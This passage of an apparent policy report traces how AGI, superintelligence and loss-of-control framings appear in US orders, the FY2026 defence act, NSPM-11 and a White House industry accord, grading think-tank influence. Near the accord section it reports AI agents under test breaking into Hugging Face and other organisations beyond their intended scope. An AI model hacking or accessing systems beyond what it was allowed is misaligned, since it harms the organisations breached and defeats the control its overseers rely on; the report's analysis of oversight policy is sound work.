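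The Action Plan is a much better-documented source. Trump cites it in the first paragraph of the order, so the borrowing counts as "traced". He also gave the energy secretary 240 days to review which federal laboratories have robots that could run AI-directed experiments. The review is a practical response to the plan's warning that scientists also need to run more experiments.

The order comes closest to the AGI literature where it describes agents that "automate research workflows". But the automated-research framing concerns research on AI itself, while the fields in the order are mostly outside AI, though they include semiconductors. Trump promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but he describes no feedback loop and no policy for supervising one, so this framing is absent too. Agents able to run a fusion programme may well also be able to run an AI laboratory,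 as proponents of the framing could argue, but the order contains no provisions for that.

### AGI in a defence statute

Less than a month later, Congress put the term "AGI" into law. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) contains the text and dates its enactment to December 18, 2025.

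The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons", assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and plan defences. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Its mandate closely fits the preparedness framing, since Congress wants plans for several futures without committing to a date.

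The proposal came from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and one of the four senators behind the 2024 roadmap. He introduced *S. 2604* (2025) on July 31, 2025, with one Democratic cosponsor, according to AIP's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The law firm Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes an AGI steering committee in section 1626 of a committee version of the annual defence bill. That version was probably the Senate's. When the House passed its bill in September, Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) highlighted amendments on the Pentagon's use of AI tools and on hostile AI, but none that created such a committee.

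AGORA dates the proposal to March 14, 2025, more than four months before Rounds introduced his bill. That is probably the date of S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill, rather than evidence of an earlier source. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* explains that the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference and released it on December 8 as an amendment to S. 1071. The wording on AGI became noticeably more cautious between July and December.

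| Subject | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Adversaries | Their trajectory "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their uses of AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI |
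| Strategy | Adoption of AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adoption, governance and oversight of "advanced or general purpose" AI, with technical guardrails as well |
| Human control | Not mentioned | How commanders keep oversight, and whether people can override AI |
| Money | New methods such as purchase commitments and loans | Broad requirements for funding, staff and infrastructure |

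The four senators' roadmap had asked Congress to define AGI. Rounds's bill did so, but the negotiators (or somebody before them) removed the definition. Without one, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's, under which AGI can match or exceed people at "any task". That is a much harder standard to meet than the "most cognitive tasks" in Rounds's bill. The generals on the committee could easily disagree about which standard they are planning for, as the players in RAND's "Day After AGI" games did.

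The final wording on adversaries is better than Rounds's because it leaves the committee to find out whether America's rivals have AGI as a goal. Rounds had assumed in his wording that they do, which the China commission had claimed without giving evidence.

The clause on overriding AI brings the act closer to the loss-of-control framing than the bill was. The framing is mild, because Congress was asking how officers will supervise AI they have chosen to use, and did not suggest there that the system might resist them.

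The route from the roadmap through the bill to the act is graded "traced" because Rounds put his name to the roadmap and the bill, and the act repeats long passages of the bill, including the expiry date. It is less clear whether a think tank gave him the idea. RAND's paper on five national security problems had covered several of the same subjects in February 2025, so the grade for RAND is "parallel". The most promising lead to a think-tank source is the list of technologies that the committee has to follow, which includes neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates nerve cells) and applications of cognitive science. Someone who expected AGI to come from larger language models would have had little reason to add either. An earlier think-tank paper with the same list would justify a higher grade.

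The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation includes section 1535 in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* and credits itself with helping a neighbouring section on AI assessment survive the negotiations. The list is evidence of what the group wanted, but weak evidence of who first thought of the committee. The Institute for Law & AI also ranked the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions.

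If the secretary kept to the April deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by October 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. Congress didn't require the Pentagon to announce the meetings, so the report due in January may be the first public sign of what the members think.

Some in Congress wanted to go further in the next defence act. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from With Honor, a group that works with veterans in Congress, includes two on AGI. One would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Although these were initial proposals and not law, they suggest that the term had become easier to use in Congress than in the White House.

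The administration's own strategies that winter were mostly about adoption and standards, so they belong mainly to the diffusion framing. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 calls for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 focuses on getting the newest commercial models to Pentagon staff within weeks of their release.

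### One danger, measured in secret

The next important text was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026. It contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Trump acknowledges that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", but the only one the order covers in any detail is hacking.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a testing procedure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, works with its partners to develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold. A developer can then volunteer a model still in development, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government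 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer jointly choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

Biden's 2023 order identified dangerous models by three kinds of danger and a computing threshold. Trump's drafters kept one of the dangers and dropped the computing threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had noted that better algorithms make a fixed threshold obsolete, and testing a model's abilities directly avoids that problem. But officials learn nothing from such tests before training begins, and outsiders can't see where the new threshold lies or judge whether it is sensible.

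The preparedness framing appears only in relation to cyberattacks, and the theft framing appears in a single line of policy about protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. Loss of control is absent. In section 4, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This wording presumes that a person ordered each break-in. An agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative doesn't fit the section well, because a prosecution needs a person to charge.

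### From ninety days to thirty

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software weaknesses alarmed officials that spring, probably prompted the order. The order doesn't name the model, and the evidence for the link is circumstantial. The House Republican Policy Committee's background note, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), cites an April World Economic Forum article on Mythos and cybersecurity. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration over models that could dramatically accelerate cyber threats. The timing also fits, and a new model with unusual hacking abilities would explain why the order has so much about software vulnerabilities and nothing about biological weapons, which both the 2023 order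 and the Action Plan had covered.

Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it."

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, and the order allows 30. The order also adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. This returns a small role to the Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute, now renamed, led the government's testing of frontier models under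 Biden.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, a note on the legal website Lawfare, calls the signed executive order nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on May 22. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the draft and the signed order forbid the creation of any mandatory licence or permit. The FDA model had therefore been defeated before the executives intervened in May.

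The executives therefore won a fairly small concession. The cut matters commercially because three months is a long time to hold back a model when competitors release new ones every few weeks. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company could have offered the government less than 90 days even under the draft. The number of days mainly sets how much time officials can reasonably ask for.

Think tanks seem to have had less influence here than companies and events. The institutes had asked for government testing of frontier models for years, and NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum, had provided for it. In 2026 one company's model seems to have moved the subject to the top of the agenda within a couple of months, and a few executives then changed the president's mind within days or weeks. The people known to have shaped the text in May are the president, his officials and those executives. The institutes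 may still have mattered earlier, since voluntary access before release was already a familiar idea, partly because of their work, and officials who need a policy quickly tend to choose one that already exists. But NSM-25 had already put that idea into practice, so it is the likelier source, and the grade for any think tank is "parallel".

### NSPM-11 beside NSM-25

Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is much shorter and is addressed to 15 officials instead of 26. It contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It covers AI in the "national security enterprise", meaning the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

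| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where AI is going | The drivers of progress "show little sign of abating" | No forecast; AI "will be among the most transformative technologies" | Forecast cut |
| Frontier models | Defined by comparison with the best current performance | Undefined; security staff should get them "without delay" | Term kept, definition cut |
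| Tests before public release | Commerce leads voluntary tests, including for autonomy | None; the order of June 2 covers cyber abilities only | Cut |
| Tests of the government's own systems | Agencies test under a common framework | The NSA and the intelligence director write standard methods; plans for a test range | Kept and expanded |
| Theft | "Critical technical artifacts"; review of foreign investments | Partnerships with willing companies, including against "malicious distillation attacks" | Refocused |
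| Foreign AI | Review of intelligence priorities on threats to American AI | Priority for collecting intelligence on foreign AI that poses a threat | Widened |
| Control | "System autonomy" as a risk; the 2023 clause on evading human control | "Controllability" and "steerability" | Renamed and narrowed |
| Limits on use | A framework of prohibited and "high impact" uses | A new governance policy within 90 days | Replaced |

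Trump's memorandum omits the forecast in Biden's text. The omission is easy to overlook because the opening claim about transformative technology sounds bolder than anything in Biden's, but that claim is about AI's importance to the military. The memorandum calls for annual reviews because capabilities are "rapidly evolving", but it doesn't predict how they will change.

Trump also promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This is closer to the race framing than anything in NSM-25, where the "decisive edge" came from radar and satellites. But he expects to get the advantage "through these efforts", meaning faster purchasing, better training and more computing power. He doesn't tie the country's lead to crossing a threshold, so the race and arrival framings are still absent. The diffusion framing appears throughout the memorandum as adoption by government.

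The changes to testing matter more for the AGI literature. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute was to test whether a new model could act maliciously on its own or build other dangerous models. NSPM-11 gives the Commerce Department no task, and its tests check, from a buyer's perspective, whether a system is secure and works as intended. The Action Plan still calls for the institute's successor to evaluate frontier models for security risks, but it isn't binding.

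The legal definition of "dual-use foundation model" also disappeared with little notice. The Biden administration had carried the definition's clause on evading human control from the 2023 order into NSM-25, where it arguably outlasted the order. NSPM-11 has its own list of definitions, which includes neither "dual-use foundation model" nor "AI safety".

### Control over the vendors

Two of the new definitions look as if they came from AI safety research, and researchers who worry about AI resisting its operators could accept both as written. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" as the ability to shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. Agencies must prioritize research on both.

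The policy attached to them mostly concerns the risk that a supplier withdraws its product or changes how it behaves during a military operation. Under the "assurance" pillar, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) identifies this clause as a main point for contractors.

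The two kinds of control can conflict. A developer usually understands its model better than the customer does and may be the first to notice it behaving badly. Under NSPM-11, the developer would need the government's approval before making a material change. That is reasonable for a weapon in use, because otherwise a company could decide when a missile defence system works. But it also makes agencies rely more on their own ability to monitor their systems, which is why the research on controllability matters.

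Loss of control is graded "parallel", again only in engineering terms. The Action Plan's passage on interpretability, control and robustness is the closest earlier text and the most likely source. IFP probably influenced that passage, so it may have had a small, indirect influence on this one.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* justifies replacing NSM-25 by blaming it for "ideological mandates" and "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The first complaint presumably refers to NSM-25's provisions on bias and discrimination. A basis for the second is hard to find in the text, since Biden had told agencies to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete. Neither complaint is about the forecast or the treatment of frontier models, so there is no sign that officials cut these passages because they had considered the ideas behind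 them and disagreed.

Reactions to the memorandum depended on each group's main concern. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had counted the AGI committee as a win six months earlier. The memorandum's full effect also depends on texts that were not yet out when these groups responded. The Pentagon had until September 3 to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex was due by the same date.

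The memorandum's most specific new idea is in its provisions on theft, which address distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. An attacker can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a very large number of questions and collecting the answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, so physical security at a data centre doesn't prevent it. The company that runs the model is best placed to notice the unusual traffic, so the concern more likely reached the White House from AI companies than from think tanks.

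Other parts of the same clause are closer to what the institutes proposed. They allow agencies to help companies vet their staff, protect their data centres and carry out security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". RAND and IFP had both argued for government help with security, but Congress legislated on the subject before the memorandum was issued. Another section of the defence act, 6601, required the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, as Lawfare explained. Trump's memorandum assigns the new partnerships to the same centre. The grade for RAND and IFP is "parallel", and the act is the more likely immediate source.

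## "Super Intelligence" in official texts since September 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order and a memorandum on advanced AI that contained neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, used the new term at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. By October 4 the term appeared in the names of a set of talks with China, an executive order, an agreement with six companies and a federal task force.

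Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer in the trade publication Defense One, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art". The order that made the term official supports this reading, though someone who knew the term from the literature on AGI could take the change as an announcement that AI far beyond human ability had arrived.

### An old definition under a new name

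On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order doesn't change the wording of laws, and agencies don't have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or presidential documents.

Section 3 of Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. The legal definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same definition for "AI".

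Section 1, on the order's purpose, is bolder. Trump claims that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". None of his orders has come closer to the arrival framing. But he sets no threshold, and he describes systems that "amplify human ingenuity". *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper on deterrence by sabotage, was about AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which would leave human ingenuity a much smaller role. A framing also needs a consequence for policy to count as present, and the only one here is a change of vocabulary. The arrival framing is therefore graded "absent".

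The change does take away a useful word. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains the usual order, in which AGI comes after today's AI and superintelligence comes after AGI. Under the executive order, AGI and spam filters would both be kinds of "Super Intelligence". The Pentagon committee that Congress created to plan for AGI will have to use this vocabulary in its report, so its members will need another term for AI that goes far beyond people.

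The definition may be temporary. Kratsios had 60 days, until November 28, to send the president a proposed legal definition that reflects the capabilities described in section 1. He also had to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, calls this the one part of the order that could matter later, since a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under existing laws. Only Congress can change the legal definition, and the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public.

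Kratsios could easily keep the old definition and change only the name, but that would be pointless. If he took section 1 literally, he would need a test for systems that do "much more" than automate human intelligence.

### How agencies used the term

The Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, provides the clearest evidence of what the renaming changed. Its "Data and Super Intelligence Implementation Plan" is dated September 1, three weeks before Trump's UN speech, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Unless the command came up with the term before Trump did, staff wrote a plan for AI and changed the title later. The plan's content also suggests this. The command is to catalogue its data over about six months, appoint people to manage it, train staff and then give them approved software. Its data officer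 said, "You literally cannot have SI without good data", which makes more sense if "SI" means machine learning than if it means a superhuman mind.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports a new logo and web address, with existing programmes and contracts unaffected. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, promised to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure "decisive military superiority across every domain". His words don't fit the race framing, because he was talking about systems the Pentagon already runs and did not tie superiority to being the first to cross a threshold.

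The Justice Department's use of the term is just as ordinary. The department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the task force's purpose as guarding against "the misuse of SI" by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Replacing "SI" with "AI" would not change the meaning. The task force coordinates investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and takes over the work of an earlier Artificial Intelligence Task Force. As in the June order on cybersecurity, the danger comes from people who use AI to break the law.

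Trump went further than his order. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on October 8 that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", though the order places no duty on private parties and has no penalties. In late November he complained that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence". He wrote that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would "soon be making that term mandatory", but didn't explain how. Billy Binion of the magazine Reason compared this to the language policing that conservatives had criticised progressives for (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*).

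| Text | What "Super Intelligence" means in it | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue with China, September 25 | Part of the American name for talks on AI | Next exchange by November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14434, September 29 | The same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law | New definition due in 60 days |
| White House Accord, September 29 | In the title; the commitments concern "frontier models" | Deadlines added on December 3 |
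| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | Undefined; "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" | Report due in 120 days |
| Justice Department memorandum, October 13 | A technology that people can misuse for fraud and other crimes | None in its six tasks |

All the dates in the table are deadlines for officials or companies. As in Biden's 2024 memorandum, none is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability.

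### Where the name came from

It isn't possible to tell from the wording alone where Trump got the term, because "superintelligence" was in wide use by 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it as the title of a well-known book in 2014. Greg Brockman of OpenAI co-wrote an essay on governing superintelligence in May 2023, and Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Think tanks and researchers used the word too, but Trump could have come across it in the news.

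The proposal to rename all of AI is much more distinctive, and it fits poorly with what the institutes wanted. Those who wrote about superintelligence needed the word for something that didn't exist yet, so a researcher who wanted officials to prepare for it had little reason to suggest that they also use the word for chatbots.

The dates rule out few of the possible influences. An open letter by employees came out in July, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, ten days before the UN speech. Either was early enough to have drawn the president's attention to powerful AI, but that would explain his interest in the subject better than his dislike of the word "artificial".

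Trump's account of who changed the name does little to show how the term reached official texts. He told reporters that the "biggest, smartest and greatest people anywhere in the world" had changed it, Business Today reports. He could have meant the heads of the AI companies, but he named nobody. A speechwriter's draft or a remark by someone who was in the room would be better evidence.

Trump's reasons were all about how the old name sounds. "It's not artificial. It's very powerful", he said on the morning of the order, and he compared "artificial intelligence" to "fake news". Hindustan Times places the change in the context of public hostility to AI, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Branding explains both the timing and the definition, and both would be strange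 if Trump had come to believe that machines were about to surpass people. The four grades apply to framings, not single words, but on this evidence no think tank could claim more than "parallel" here.

### Talks under two names

The United States announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents on September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. According to the American account in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), both governments had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials evidently took "Super Intelligence" to be the American name for AI, and the order defined it the same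 way four days later.

The incident channel, a way to explain an accident quickly, is a reasonable answer to the instability that RAND warned of in February 2025, and CNAS recommended talks with China on AI security that March. However, the US and China had already held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and hotlines are familiar from the Cold War. The institutes' contribution to this form of the preparedness framing is therefore graded "parallel", because earlier diplomacy is the likelier source.

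### The accord, commitment by commitment

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on September 29 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the one-page accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

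Under the first commitment, the one that bears on AGI, companies must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

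The accord uses the loss-of-control framing, in plainer language than Trump had signed before. Unlike his June order, it covers an agent that breaks into a computer without being asked to. It also restores some of the concern about autonomy that his June memorandum had dropped, but assigns the monitoring to companies instead of a government institute.

Recent events are enough to explain this. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The people at the White House table ran the companies where this had happened, so they already knew it was possible. The grade for think tanks is "parallel", because the companies and the incidents are likelier sources. The word "unintended"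 is also mild, since it covers a badly configured test as well as a model that hides its aims, and a signatory could be worried about only the first.

The other three commitments provide for checks on the first. An internal team makes sure that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. None of the three contains a claim about what advanced AI will be like, so on their own they carry none of the seven framings. They closely resemble the accounting rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, these companies have had to maintain internal financial controls and an independent audit committee of the board, and the larger ones also need an outside auditor to vouch for the controls. The accord's structure seems to be based on these rules, which every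 chief executive in the room already knew.

The outside auditor has a source closer in time, Amodei's essay, which had proposed three steps: embedding evaluators from outside organisations in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Seventeen days later Amodei signed an accord that included outside evaluation. But outside audits of AI were a common proposal by then, and an auditor who visits to check the controls is less intrusive than an evaluator who works inside the company. The grade is again "parallel", and companies are a likelier source than think tanks.

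The accord omits Amodei's second step. The signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards and best practices but made no commitment on pace. Amodei had also written that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry (the automated-research framing), but none of the four commitments addresses this. They also omit the race, arrival, theft and diffusion framings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vice President JD Vance praised this choice of cooperation with the companies over regulation (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

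The accord's main weakness is its auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to measure. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common accounting standards and can lose their licences. Auditors of AI models had no comparable standards or licensing.

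Officials and the companies took up part of this problem on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. The deadlines still make the accord easier to assess, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The signatories had also written that it "may make sense" to put the commitments into law as the technology develops, so later legislation could make the voluntary audit mandatory.

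### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force with a post on his social network on October 4. The post contains few instructions, although a post could in principle direct agencies as an order does, since legal effect depends on substance rather than form. According to the text in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), the force will coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

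The force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, but the post doesn't name them or Kratsios, who was drafting the definition of "Super Intelligence". The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Think tanks could count as public interest groups, but the post doesn't list them separately.

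The post's claims about the technology concern its scale. Trump wrote that many people say Super Intelligence is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Both comparisons fit the diffusion framing better than a race to a threshold, because countries gained from steam power and the internet by using them widely. He also assumed that the United States was already ahead, which is ordinary leadership language.

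Clayton came closer to the race framing when he told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high", a remark that STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) relays from Reuters. The official definition makes the remark hard to interpret. If "Super Intelligence" is only another name for AI, nobody can still be first to reach it, so Clayton must have meant either keeping a lead or reaching some further capability that he didn't specify. A remark in an interview also doesn't assign anyone a task, and the post itself doesn't use the race framing.

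The force's first assignment fits the preparedness framing. The force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It is also expected to review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Several institutes had already asked for a national database of AI incidents, but the summer's break-ins are a more immediate reason for the review, so the grade is "parallel". If the 120 days began with Trump's post, the report is due on February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon's committee has to give Congress its views on AGI.

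## Why some framings were taken up and others were not

Officials of both parties adopted the ideas of testing advanced models, protecting them from theft and spreading their use. Loss of control first appeared in strategy documents in 2023, was reduced to an engineering problem under Trump and partly returned in September 2026. No presidential strategy tied the country's future to reaching AGI first. At least five explanations for this pattern are plausible, and they make different predictions.

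- Usability: officials avoid terms that an agency can't measure or act on. AGI should be missing wherever a legal duty would depend on it, and its replacements should be things somebody can count or test.
- Drafters: framings enter with the people who write the text. New drafters should bring new framings, even if the law and the party in power stay the same.
- Coalition: a framing survives if it suits the people who govern. Competition with China should pass under any president, while a coalition that dislikes talk of loss of control should rename it or cut it.
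- Events: officials move after something has happened, and forecasts alone don't move them. New policies should follow incidents closely and cover the same kind of harm.
- Companies: AI companies reach officials directly. Official vocabulary should appear in company documents first, and think tanks should mostly add detail.

More than one of these can be true.

### A term with too many definitions

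AGI is hard to use as a legal term because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and better evidence about what AI can do won't end that disagreement. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades earlier had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, other researchers largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI. The paper compares this with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called contested concepts. Such concepts carry approval and have several parts, and rival groups each use the disagreement over them to their own advantage.

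SCSP and the China commission both wanted the United States to win a race to AGI, but the definitions they used differed on whether AGI already existed. The scale that SCSP cited in January 2025 counted the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, while the commission's definition required a system to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. If an order had required companies to notify the government when they built AGI, notices would already have been due under the first definition, but a company could have gone years without filing one under the second.

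It is also unclear when a country "has" AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that a system might reach AGI inside a laboratory long before anyone outside could use it, because of legal or strategic limits on release. An official writing the race framing into an order would have to decide whether the race ends when the system reaches AGI or when people outside the laboratory can use it.

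The measures that officials chose instead of AGI fit the usability explanation well. Biden's 2023 order used a count of computing operations, and Trump's June 2026 order relies on tests of hacking ability. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also call for stricter precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, not when it reaches general intelligence. One reason is that such capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. OpenAI uses "AGI" freely in public, so its choice suggests that the obstacle to using the term in rules is more practical than political.

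"Agentic AI", the general term for AI agents, is a useful comparison. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of it in major treaties, statutes or regulations. Existing laws generally cover these systems under broader terms such as "AI system". Yet in the June 2026 order Trump told prosecutors to pursue people who break into computers by "employing AI agents". The vague term does little harm there because the crime is the break-in, which the law already defines. Officials evidently accept an undefined term if no duty depends on it.

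### Drafters and their former employers

Political scientists have some evidence, mostly from Congress, that personal connections matter. Lerner counted how often members of Congress cited 133 think tanks in speeches and called think-tank staff to testify. He compared these counts with the number of people at each think tank who had worked in the federal government or Congress, or had been lobbyists. Among think tanks of similar age, spending and ideology, those with ten more such employees had about 20 to 30 more citations and 70 to 200 more appearances at hearings.

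The larger figures may be unreliable, since most of the institutes had four or fewer such employees. Causation could also run the other way, because a prominent institute can more easily hire former officials. Lerner himself warns that citations and testimony are probably better measures of support for a member's existing beliefs than of original influence.

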